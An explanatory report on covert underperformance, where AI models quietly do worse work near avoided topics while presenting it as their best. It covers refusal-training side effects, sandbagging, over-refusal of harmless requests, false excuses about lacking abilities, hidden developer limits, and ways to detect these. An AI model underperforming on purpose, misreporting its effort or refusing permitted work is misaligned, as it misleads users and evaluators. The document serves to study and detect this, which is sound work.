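# Covert underperformance as a side effect of training AI models to avoid topics

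## What covert underperformance is, and how it differs from refusal

Covert underperformance is work by an AI model that is worse than the model could do but is presented as a normal attempt. The term describes the result and doesn't imply intent. Companies that build language models routinely use avoidance training, which teaches a model to refuse, deflect or stay away from certain subjects. This training may also lower the quality of the model's work on nearby tasks, which are permitted requests that share words, subject matter or skills with an avoided topic. Whether it does, and whether anyone would notice, are open questions in AI safety.

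Take a routine coding job. A programmer asks a chat model for a script that receives payment notices from PayPal and records them, and mentions that the script is for a website run by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has banned. Suppose the model's developer trained it not to discuss Falun Gong. The script itself has nothing to do with religion or politics. The model could still reply in any of four ways:

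- Full help: the script is as good as the one the model would write for a football club.
- Explicit refusal: the model writes no code and says openly that it won't.
- Openly limited help: the model writes part of the script, or a simplified version, and states what is missing.
- Covert underperformance: the script has a password sitting in plain view and never checks where the notices come from, and a cheerful note underneath describes it as secure.

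The example is close to a real test. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the security company CrowdStrike, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong. For a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote badly flawed payment code and described it as following PayPal's best practices. Lawfare, a law and security publication, suspected CrowdStrike of picking out the worst results.

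Covert underperformance can also happen outside coding. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes the example question "What's the story of Tiananmen Square?" The approved answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre. OpenAI marks two other answers as violations. One is a flat refusal, and the other is three fluent paragraphs about the square's monuments, its national celebrations and the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, with no mention of 1989. Only readers who already knew about the massacre would notice the omission, while others would think they had the full story.

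A reply counts as covert underperformance only if the same model could have done better and nothing in the reply discloses the shortfall. Some real behaviour is hard to classify. In *Won't vs. Can't*, a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether it was "physically" able to draw various things using text characters. For a cat or a mango, the model answered yes. For a bomb or tear gas, it answered that it had no ability to draw pictures at all. About three quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects tested produced this split, and none produced the reverse. This is best classed as an explicit refusal with a misleading explanation. The user can see that the model has refused, but the stated reason is false, and a user who believes it will conclude that the model lacks the skill. Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often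 its models do this, or why.

Developers' own rules make roughly the same distinction. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should not give a weaker answer while implying that this is its best. OpenAI similarly wants a model to be explicit when it cannot fulfil an instruction. These are training targets, and models do not always meet them. When OpenAI tested several of its models against its *Model Spec*, overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Those figures average over many kinds of rule, so they don't show how often models covertly underperform.

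### How developers train a model to refuse

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. The resulting model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add five more questions, since the training text contains both patterns. It already has much of the finished model's skill, including knowledge of how to write a payment script.

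To turn the text-continuing model into an assistant, the developer fine-tunes it on conversations in which the assistant behaves as the developer wants. The arithmetic is much the same as before, but the set of texts is far smaller and more selective. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes answers, a grader (often another model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This stage doesn't require showing the model a correct answer, as long as some of its answers score better than others.

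Refusal training is the most common form of avoidance training, and it uses both methods. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did it for years. The training treated each request as either safe or unsafe, and taught the model to comply in full with safe requests and to decline unsafe ones with something like "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." Whether the model refused could depend on how a request was worded. When a request in dry technical language asked for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, OpenAI's o3 model supplied the figures. It refused to give the same figures when the request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

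OpenAI changed the method for GPT-5. In the fine-tuning stage, the researchers attach the written policy to a safety-related request and have a reasoning model answer it. A judge model filters out unsafe answers. The researchers then train the model on the remaining answers paired with the original request, without the policy, so it learns to respond as though it could see the policy. They aim for one of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out the dangerous detail, or a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives.

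In the reinforcement learning stage, a grader gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A clearly unsafe answer has *s* = 0 and receives no reward, however detailed or useful it is. A perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.2 receives 0.2. A refusal can score considerably higher, because helpfulness also includes giving clear reasons and constructive alternatives. In principle, then, the scheme rewards openness. But two details matter for covert underperformance. General guidance, as Yuan and colleagues define it, need not include a notice that something is missing, although the GPT-5 answer they print does. And the helpfulness score rates the answer against the request, not against the best answer the model could have written.

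This training adjusts the same weights that produce the model's ordinary work, rather than adding a separate filter, so a change aimed at one topic can affect others. The familiar example is over-refusal, the explicit refusal of a harmless request. OpenAI's older policy on wrongdoing told a model to refuse any request that too closely resembled one for illicit instructions, so a model following it would also refuse some harmless ones.

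### Four causes of the same weak answer

Suppose the Falun Gong script comes back full of holes. Reading the script will not settle why.

The weakness may be a side effect of training. In that case, the developer trained the model to avoid a subject, but the training changed something broader and unintentionally worsened work that merely mentions the subject. Askell and Carlsmith write that training even quite narrow behaviour "often has broad effects" on how Claude understands itself. CrowdStrike raised a related possibility for DeepSeek-R1, comparing its results to emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example), but said it lacked the information to determine the cause. This report is about the side effect, but an investigator has to rule out the other possible causes.

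One rival explanation is sandbagging, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines as the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations. A sandbagging model performs badly for a purpose, such as looking too weak to be dangerous. The paper cites earlier experiments showing that leading models can underperform selectively when instructed to, and that some have done so unprompted as part of wider scheming. Sandbagging requires the model to tell good answers from bad ones and then choose the bad ones. Underperformance as a side effect of training doesn't require this, because the model might have no representation of a better answer when it writes the worse one.

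The developer may also have put the limit there on purpose. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, reports that Anthropic had its Claude Fable model silently give worse answers when a classifier detected work on developing frontier language models, until public anger led the company to make the restriction visible. To a user, a deliberate limit and a side effect can look identical. The evidence that separates them is mostly inside the company, and Forethought thinks outsiders would find it very hard to detect an undisclosed limit that affected only a small share of users.

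A model may also perform poorly because it lacks the skill. Models write insecure code for all sorts of clients, and some requests are unlike anything in the training data. This explanation is often correct, so it should be the default until there is evidence against it.

Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, tries to formalise some of these distinctions. The term "defeat device" comes from the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions only while they ran. Under Ferrara's definition, some property of the input must distinguish tests from ordinary use, the model's behaviour must change with that property without the model or its operators declaring the change, and the change must produce a better result on the test's stated criterion. An open refusal does not meet the definition because it is not concealed. Nor does a general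 drop in quality on unfamiliar inputs, because no particular property of the input triggers it. The definition takes no account of intent, so it applies whether an operator installed the mechanism or it emerged from training.

Most of this also applies to avoided topics, except that the trigger is a subject and no test need be involved. But a sensitive subject may be one on which the model had little training text, perhaps because the developer removed it. The quality of its work would then fall whenever the subject came up, even though the model was not underperforming covertly. Ferrara's distinction between a concealed switch and ordinary weakness is harder to apply in such a case. It is easiest to apply when the subject makes no difference to the work, as with the payment script, since PayPal's notices arrive in the same format whoever runs the website. A model might also do slightly worse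 because a task is unfamiliar and worse still because of how its developer trained it.

### Why silence matters

A refusal is annoying, but it gives the user accurate information. A programmer who gets one can try another model, hire someone or write the script alone. A programmer who gets a weak script with a reassuring note will probably install it, and the harm comes later, when someone finds the flaw. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a related problem in tasks where models chose between activities. Some of the models leaned towards activities they rated as their own preference, and people who read only the final answers were likely to be significantly misled. This is a bias in what a model recommends rather than a loss of quality, but in both cases the answer looks normal and the user has no second answer to compare it with.

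When a model underperforms without saying so, developers also miss the complaints that would lead them to fix it. Over-refusals are easy to notice because they tend to use stock phrases. Users post them online, and companies respond. OpenAI, for example, moved away from all-or-nothing refusals, and Yuan and colleagues say that requests its models used to refuse can now get general information. A user who gets a bad script will, at most, complain about the script. They have no reason to connect the missing security check with two words about the client, and would have to run the request again without those words to find out.

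Covert underperformance is a more serious problem for people who test models, because a capability test assumes that the model is performing as well as it can. Anthropic's safety policy depends on measuring what its models can do, and its researchers warn in *Won't vs. Can't* that if a model underperforms on questions about harmful capabilities, the company could underestimate the danger and release it with too few safeguards. Their concern is sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, but the score would be misleading in the same way if training to avoid virology, for example, had caused the model to give thin answers about it unintentionally.

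Testing a version of the model without its harmlessness training helps with this, as Anthropic notes, though even these versions often behave differently when they detect a test. Such testing helps less with side effects. If refusal training has made the released model worse at some permitted task, a version that never had the training won't show the damage, and its good results would overstate how well the released model does that task.

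Researchers need to find out whether avoidance spreads from the topics a developer chose to tasks it meant to leave alone, and what form the spread takes. This spread is a case of spillover, a change in behaviour on tasks that the training did not target. Over-refusal shows that avoidance can spread as open refusal, but not whether it can also spread as lower quality. An experiment that measures only refusals or only quality can easily get the wrong answer. If researchers count only refusals, a model that stops declining Falun Gong's coding jobs and starts doing them badly will seem to have improved. If they measure only quality and score every refusal as zero, a model that openly declines half the time and works perfectly the other half will look like one that covertly does mediocre work.

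## How avoidance training could produce quietly worse work

Training a model to avoid a subject could make its permitted work worse, without making it refuse, in at least four ways. The training could shift internal activity that many subjects share. It could teach the model to behave like an evasive assistant. It could reward weak answers that a grader mistakes for good ones, or leave the model with too little practice. All four could contribute to a single bad payment script, but each should cause a different pattern of damage, so experiments should be able to tell them apart.

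### Shared internal representations

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand, called an activation, and each layer adjusts these numbers before passing them on. Researchers treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and they often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. The further an activation lies in that direction, the more the concept affects what the model writes.

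Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = *m*(harmful) − *m*(harmless)

This gives a candidate direction for each layer and for each of the last few tokens before the reply. The researchers kept the candidate, *r*, that worked best on a separate set of prompts. When they added *r* to the activations, models refused harmless requests. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers removed the part of every activation that lay along *r*, models answered harmful requests they had previously refused. Both effects appeared in all 13 chat models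 tested, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about Falun Gong. Each update changes the weights so that such questions move the activation further along *r*. But the weights respond to features that other prompts share, such as the name itself or the mention of a banned religious group, so the request for a payment script also moves the activation along *r*. If the shift is large enough, the model refuses. If it is smaller, the model writes the script, but its activations differ from the ones that would have produced its best code. On this account, covert underperformance occurs when a prompt partly activates the refusal mechanism but not enough to cause a refusal.

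The risk depends on how much different kinds of refusal have in common. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction in the model's activations for each of 11 kinds, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet pushing along any of them had nearly the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, a strong push along each direction raised refusals above 90% for both harmful and harmless requests. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features. They found a small core of features shared by all 11 kinds of refusal, and a larger set that affected the style of particular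 kinds.

Refusal involves more than one direction, though. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found cone-shaped regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal, as well as directions that control it independently of one another. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that, after safety fine-tuning, several directions at right angles to the dominant one also predict refusal.

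The number of directions needed to control refusal seems to depend on why the model is refusing. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in two small models. Five were not enough to control refusals in general, such as declining to explain nuclear fusion because an instruction says to refuse everything. Refusing a banned political subject may be more like following that instruction than like recognising harm. If so, training on the ban might not move the direction that Arditi and colleagues found, and its side effects might appear elsewhere in the model.

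Researchers also disagree about which layers are involved. *Refusal Steering* (2025), a study of sensitive topics in an 80-billion-weight Qwen model, found the strongest link with refusal in the deeper layers. The signal was thinly spread within those layers, and the ten largest components of the refusal direction made up only 1.9% of its total size. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) compared 24 open models and also found refusal widely distributed across layers, especially in very large models. But *C-ΔΘ* (2026) located the most important components of one Llama model in its first six layers and its last, with the middle largely untouched. Earlier research places much of a model's reasoning in those middle layers. If that pattern is general, refusal training could change how a model recognises a subject and begins its reply without much affecting how it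 works out the code.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence that this mechanism can lower performance without causing visible refusals. The researchers found a feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini that controlled refusal, and held it at a high value whatever the prompt. The model refused more unsafe requests, as intended. But its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 68.8% to 36.0%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 82.5% to 35.6%. The researchers checked the benchmark answers for refusals and found none. On MMLU, the model picked option C far too often.

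A control experiment makes this result much weaker evidence. When the same team amplified a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy, a topic with no obvious connection to refusal, performance fell at least as much. The damage may therefore come from forcing any feature to an unusual value. The team also intervened in a running model rather than training it. The experiment shows that a disturbance inside a model can ruin its work without producing a refusal, but it doesn't show that refusal training causes such a disturbance.

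If shared representations are responsible, quality should fall as a prompt activates the refusal directions more strongly, whatever its subject. Cancelling that activity while the model runs should restore quality without further training, and such a recovery would be strong evidence for this mechanism. A failure to recover would not rule it out, because the intervention may miss part of the refusal. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) reports backup refusal features that stay dormant until researchers suppress others. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, the written reasoning also carries part of the refusal.

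### The sort of assistant that evades

Avoidance training could also make a model more evasive in general by changing the character it plays. Florian Dietz, who writes about AI safety, raised this possibility in response to research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code also made it express a wish to harm people. Dietz assumes that fine-tuning teaches a model the easiest change that meets the objective, which may be broader than the change the developer intended. Refusal training aims to stop a model cooperating with harmful requests, and the model could meet that objective by opposing the user, lying to them or evading the question. Dietz asked whether anyone had tested if refusal training strengthens these broader habits.

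Dietz also suggested writing test prompts for each habit and running them on an ordinary model, a released model with refusal training, and a model with much heavier refusal training. If the tendency to mislead users grew from one model to the next, that would support the hypothesis. To detect covert underperformance, the prompts would need to include permitted tasks with gradable answers, since a model can evade a question without lying.

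A theory from Anthropic helps predict what avoidance training will do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns in pretraining to imitate a huge range of people and fictional characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. Somebody who slips security holes into code unasked is probably malicious or careless, so a model trained on such code becomes broadly misaligned. When the prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of bad character, and the broad misalignment doesn't appear.

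Marks and colleagues apply this reasoning to a form of avoidance. A developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) confidential could train it to say either that it doesn't know of such instructions or that it can't disclose them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is untrue, and the theory predicts that training on it will make the Assistant more willing to lie.

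The effect of refusal training should therefore depend on what the refusals say. A pharmacist who openly declines to sell a drug is no more likely than anyone else to dilute the next customer's prescription, and may well be less likely. Honest refusals should push the Assistant towards the character of someone who has firm limits but otherwise does the job properly. False excuses and changes of subject suggest someone who hides things from customers, and that person might also hand over poor code and say it is secure.

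Some models give false excuses, as Claude 3 Sonnet did when it denied being able to draw, and these can arise without a developer choosing them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, extracted a refusal direction from LLaMA 1 7B, which had only been pretrained. Adding this direction often produced an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. But honest and false reasons may be separable inside a model, in which case a developer could in principle strengthen one without the other. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found different directions for refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals on safety grounds, and steering the model along them changed the reason it gave.

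Some evidence also suggests that the form of a refusal affects later behaviour. *Rethinking Harmless Refusals When Fine-Tuning Foundation Models* (Pop, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2024) used role-playing exercises to draw out bad conduct. Explicit rebuttals prevented further bad outputs much better than polite refusals did, and nearly eliminated cases in which the model wrote ethical-sounding reasoning and then acted unethically. These results concern later turns of the same conversation, not the effect of training on other tasks.

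Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their theory explains. The theory is also better at predicting what the Assistant will try to do than how well it will do it. For example, a model playing a conscientious engineer can still write insecure code because it doesn't know how to make the code secure.

Unlike the others, this mechanism predicts that the damage will depend on the character the model learns rather than the subject of the task. The model's work could suffer wherever an evasive person would cut corners, even on tasks unrelated to the avoided topic. If researchers trained two copies of a model to avoid the same questions equally often, one with honest refusals and the other with false excuses, the second copy should do worse work elsewhere.

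### Rewards for weak answers that pass

Some of a model's answers during reinforcement learning will be weaker than others by chance. If the grader penalises both full help and refusal but fails to detect weak answers, training will make weak answers more common.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model is asked a harmless chemistry question that resembles a dangerous one, and the grader has a 0.2 probability of judging it harmful. If the grader judges the question harmless, full help earns +1 and refusal earns −1. If it judges the question harmful, full help earns −5 and refusal earns +1. A weak answer contains too little detail to be penalized as harmful, so it earns +0.8 under either judgment, unless the grader detects that it is weak. Suppose the grader does so 30% of the time and gives the answer −1.

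| Reply | Request judged harmless (80%) | Request judged harmful (20%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | +1 | −5 | −0.2 |
| Explicit refusal | −1 | +1 | −0.6 |
| Weak answer | +0.8, or −1 if spotted | +0.8, or −1 if spotted | +0.26 |

The weak answer wins easily. If *p* is the probability that the grader spots the weakness, its average reward is:

0.8 × (1 − *p*) − *p* = 0.8 − 1.8*p*

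This falls below the −0.2 for full help once *p* exceeds about 56%. Above that rate, training favours full help, even with the heavy penalty for answers judged harmful. The developer can also lower that penalty. If the spotting rate stays at 30%, full help scores higher than the weak answer once the penalty drops from 5 to below 2.7.

The outcome also depends on how suspicious the request looks. With the original rewards and a 30% spotting rate, full help has the highest expected reward when the grader's probability of judging the request harmful is below about 12%, refusal does when it is above 63%, and the weak answer does in between. Nearby tasks are most likely to fall in that middle range, because they resemble something forbidden without being forbidden.

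Real graders plausibly find refusals easier to recognise than weak answers. Arditi and colleagues, for example, counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". They noted that this method can't judge whether a reply is coherent, and added a separate check for harmful content. A grader has to read a payment script closely, or run it, to notice that it never verifies the sender. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, observes that research on the internal workings of refusal typically checks whether a model complies, not how good its answer is. A company's training grader may be more thorough than these researchers' measurements.

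Work on sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, supports the general idea. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that AI assistants often give appealing but inaccurate answers, and that human feedback contributes to this, evidently because people rated some bad answers highly. That finding doesn't involve avoided topics, but the same grading error would produce the effect in the table. OpenAI's newer training could change the outcome because it also rewards safe partial answers.

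If reward causes the weaker work, the flaws should be ones the grader misses. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same prompts with different graders. One grader would only read the code, while the other would also run security tests. The second copy's code should lose the weaknesses that the tests detect and keep the ones they miss. A model trained only to imitate written refusals, without reinforcement learning, shouldn't develop the problem this way.

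### Missing practice

A model can also do worse on a subject because its training includes few good answers about it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned several models on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 unsafe requests with refusals. In a mixture like this, subjects such as counterfeiting probably appear almost entirely with refusals, so the model gets many examples of declining questions about forged banknotes and very few of explaining how a shopkeeper could recognise one.

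Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between a model's work on an avoided topic and its work on other topics. If the model already refuses nearly every question on that topic, it produces few answers for the grader to score, so training can do little to improve them. Its answers on other topics get better, so its work on the avoided topic can become noticeably worse by comparison even if the model loses no skill there.

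The gap can also arise in pretraining. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Anthropic has experimented with removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. A model that answers poorly because it lacks such knowledge is not covertly underperforming. If the gap is only in later training, the model may still have the skill from pretraining, and a few good examples in the prompt might bring it out.

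Lack of practice on an avoided topic should hurt only work that draws on knowledge of that topic. It could explain a history of Falun Gong that lacks detail, but not an insecure payment script for a Falun Gong website, so it is a poor explanation for results like CrowdStrike's. Performance on the topic should also stay at its level from before the avoidance training while performance on other topics improves. Some extra training on good answers about the topic should close the gap, but cancelling refusal activity inside the model should not close it.

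### Why the spread may show as over-refusal

Avoidance may never take this quiet form, because refusals are so easy to learn. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful instructions to three pretrained models that had not had chat training. These models refused 48% of the instructions on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. Some of the refusals before chat training may come from ChatGPT replies in the pretraining text, but LLaMA 1, whose web text was collected before ChatGPT's release, also refused about half. In the other two models, chat training seemed mainly to reinforce a mechanism that was already present. Training a model towards avoidance will therefore tend to reinforce refusals, which it already produces and which are easy to notice.

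Kim and Kim's experiments show how readily refusal spreads to harmless requests. After training on only 256 safety examples, each with a stock refusal followed by an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of the harmless requests in a test called XSTest. It refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, apparently because it had learned to refuse requests about blowing up houses. When the researchers removed the refusal sentence from the training examples and kept the explanation, compliance rose to 71%, with little change in how the model handled harmful requests. Training with the refusal sentence also made the model's first word more predictable when a request was harmful or only looked harmful. This suggests that refusal is triggered at the start of the reply rather than resulting from a gradual loss of effort.

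The same researchers attached the refusal sentence only to training examples containing a particular word. The effect was mostly limited to requests involving that word, with at least one exception. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests that mentioned shooting fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with requests involving "drug", "kill" or "steal" was unaffected. But compliance with harmless requests about money also fell, from 60% to 42%, even though "money" had not been singled out. In every case, the researchers counted replies that failed to comply.

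Kim and Kim also tested general ability and found that average benchmark scores barely differed between the versions. For Llama, they ranged from 53.3% to 54.1%. This is weaker evidence against quiet damage than it looks. All the versions had received safety training, so comparing them can't show how much the training itself reduced ability. The benchmarks were also not chosen for their closeness to the avoided subjects.

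The reward example supports the same conclusion if the developer does nothing to discourage over-refusal. Suppose refusing a harmless request earns 0 instead of −1. Refusal then earns 0.2 on average, which is more than a weak answer earns if the grader spots more than a third of weak answers. Quietly worse work becomes much more likely when developers penalise needless refusals without getting better at detecting poor work. Kim and Kim's models were trained by imitation, with no such penalty, whereas companies have been trying for years to make their chat models refuse less.

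## Telling quiet underperformance from refusal, lost skill and chance

Researchers can test for covert underperformance by giving a model the same task twice, mentioning the sensitive topic in only one version, and checking whether the work is worse in that version. Worse work could also mean that refusals distorted the average, the model lacks the skill, or the difference is due to chance.

### The quality gap

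Matched prompts are pairs of requests for the same work that differ only in whether they mention the sensitive subject. In the payment example, one prompt asks for a script for a Falun Gong website and the other asks for the same script for a football club. A grader who doesn't know which prompt produced which script gives each a score *q* between 0 and 1. Over *n* pairs, the quality gap is the average difference:

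*G* = (1/*n*) × Σ [*q*(neutral) − *q*(sensitive)]

If the scripts average 0.8 for neutral clients and 0.7 for sensitive ones, the gap is 0.1. A gap near zero means mentioning the subject made little difference.

To keep the grader blind, researchers have to replace the client's name before grading, including in the script's comments and variable names, where it may appear. If the grader is a language model, it may also have had avoidance training and may mark down work on the same subject. Running the script and sending it a forged payment notice is safer where possible, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

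The choice of neutral client also matters. Football clubs are far more common in training text than banned religious movements, so a model might write a worse script for Falun Gong merely because the request is unusual. Adding an obscure but uncontroversial client, such as a village bell-ringing society, helps separate unfamiliarity from trained avoidance of the topic. If the bell-ringers' script is just as weak, unfamiliarity is the better explanation.

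The gap covers only the requests the model attempted, so researchers should report it alongside the rates of explicit refusal and openly limited help. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports separate rates for refusal, partial refusal and compliance.

Some replies don't fit these categories. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) examined 1,743 replies in which Google's Gemma 3 failed to do what the prompt asked. Only 38 were explicit refusals. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user to "provide the full prompt". A search for explicit refusals would therefore miss 98% of these failures. If researchers graded the evasions as ordinary answers, they would record many very poor answers, even though any user could see that the model hadn't attempted the task.

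Counting every evasion as a refusal causes the opposite problem. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) measures how refusals change after unlearning (training that tries to remove a piece of knowledge or a behaviour), and instructs its judge model to count any change of subject as a refusal. That is reasonable in a study of refusals, but the answer about Tiananmen Square's monuments would then count as a refusal, although many readers wouldn't notice the omission. For covert underperformance, a better test is whether someone who sees only the reply would know that something is missing. If they wouldn't, the reply should get a quality score, however low.

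### How refusals distort the score

Suppose a model solves 90% of 50 easy coding tasks and 50% of 50 hard ones. Sensitive wording makes it refuse 40 of the easy tasks but doesn't affect the quality of its work on the rest.

| | Neutral wording | Sensitive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 45 solved of 50 attempted | 9 solved of 10 attempted |
| Hard tasks | 25 solved of 50 attempted | 25 solved of 50 attempted |
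| Share of attempted tasks solved | 70% | 57% |

The model seems to have become 13 percentage points worse, but the drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of tasks. Scoring each refusal as a failure increases the apparent drop to 36 points, because the model then solves 34 of 100 tasks, down from the original 70%. The researchers therefore compare only the 60 tasks that the model attempted under both wordings. It solves 34 of them under each wording, so they report a quality gap of zero alongside a refusal rate of 40%.

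Refusals can also hide a real drop in performance. If the model refuses 40 hard tasks instead, it solves 50 of the remaining 60, or 83%. Its success rate on those 60 could then fall 13 points before the average was back to 70% and anyone noticed. Comparing results on the same tasks corrects this error too, but it can't show how well the model would have done on the tasks it refused.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found a similar distortion in tests for bias. They collected 720 replies from three small models to prompts about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions. Researchers often discard refusals before scoring such replies, which in this case removed 154, all from Llama 3.1 8B. In one of the two sets of prompts, that model had refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Including the refusals also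 distorted the scores, because the two judge models that could distinguish between replies rated most refusals as unbiased. Since the model refused more prompts about North Koreans, its treatment of them looked better than when refusals were discarded. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates beside the scores, with a separate category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer.

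A difference in punctuation can cause a filter to miss refusals. In the second set of prompts, 20 refusals used a curly apostrophe in "can't", but the team's original filter looked only for a straight one. Without a correction, the filter would have counted them as finished answers. In a study of covert underperformance, the same error would make open refusals look like very bad work.

Luck can produce a gap as well. A chat model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a good script on one run and a bad one on the next. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a model solves 12 only with the neutral wording and 6 only with the sensitive wording, while the other 82 come out the same both ways. The gap is 6 points. If the wording made no difference, each of the 18 tasks that changed would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6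 would occur about 24% of the time. With 400 tasks in the same proportions, the split is 48 to 24, and luck would produce one at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. Researchers can also measure how large a gap chance produces by running the neutral prompt twice and comparing the results.

### Clues in the mistakes

If the gap is too large to be luck, the mistakes may help show whether the model lacks the skill. A weak programmer usually fails at the hard parts first, so it would be a little odd for one to write a script that handles refunds in several currencies but leaves the password in plain view.

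Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, tested this idea by weakening a model artificially. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to imitate a smaller one, and adjusted the strength of the change until its score on multiple-choice reasoning questions was within about 2 percentage points of their target. At the same overall score as the smaller model, the weakened model still got more hard questions right and more easy ones wrong. When they weakened it much further, up to 97% of its new mistakes were the answer D. No naturally weak model they tested favoured one letter nearly as much.

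These signs depend on the task, though. When the weakened model had to write structured requests to software tools, its mistakes looked much more like the smaller model's. A strange pattern of errors is therefore a reason to suspect that the model still has the skill, but a natural-looking pattern is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

Another clue is a score far below chance, which psychologists use to detect patients who fake an impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score about as well as someone guessing, so anyone who scores far lower must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* looked for such scores in three small models that were instructed to underperform deliberately on questions with ten options. No model scored below the 10% expected from guessing in any of the four subjects, and the lowest score was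 15.6%.

Two of the models largely ignored the instruction to do badly. The third, Llama 3 8B, answered E or F 58% of the time. On physics questions where the correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 points with this instruction. The other two could avoid correct answers if the instruction was specific enough. When the prompt asked for the least likely answer, one of them scored as low as 2.4%.

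A score far below chance would be good evidence of hidden knowledge, but a score above chance doesn't rule it out. Side effects of avoidance training probably wouldn't produce such a low score, since they don't depend on the model recognising the right answer.

### Testing whether the skill is still there

A more direct approach is elicitation, which means prompting or training a model to perform as well as it can. If a model writes poor scripts for Falun Gong, researchers can train it on a dozen good ones. That is far too few to teach programming, so a rapid improvement suggests that the model already knew how to program.

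In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied models whose hidden skill they could check, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A password-locked model does good work when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. For coding, the researchers trained a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model to copy the poor answers of a 1-billion-weight model unless the prompt contained the password. They then tried to recover the skill without the password.

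On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because one letter carries much less information than a page of code. Training on one subject often helped with others. In the talk *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, Roger (2025) described a model locked on both math and coding. Its math score rose to about 30% after training on math examples and to nearly 28% after training on coding examples.

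The examples had to be good, because when they came from a weaker model, the locked model often stayed well below its hidden level, however many examples it saw. Reinforcement learning could also recover the skill, but only if the locked model already produced a decent answer occasionally, since otherwise there was nothing to reward. The skill may therefore still be present after a failed recovery if the method was poor.

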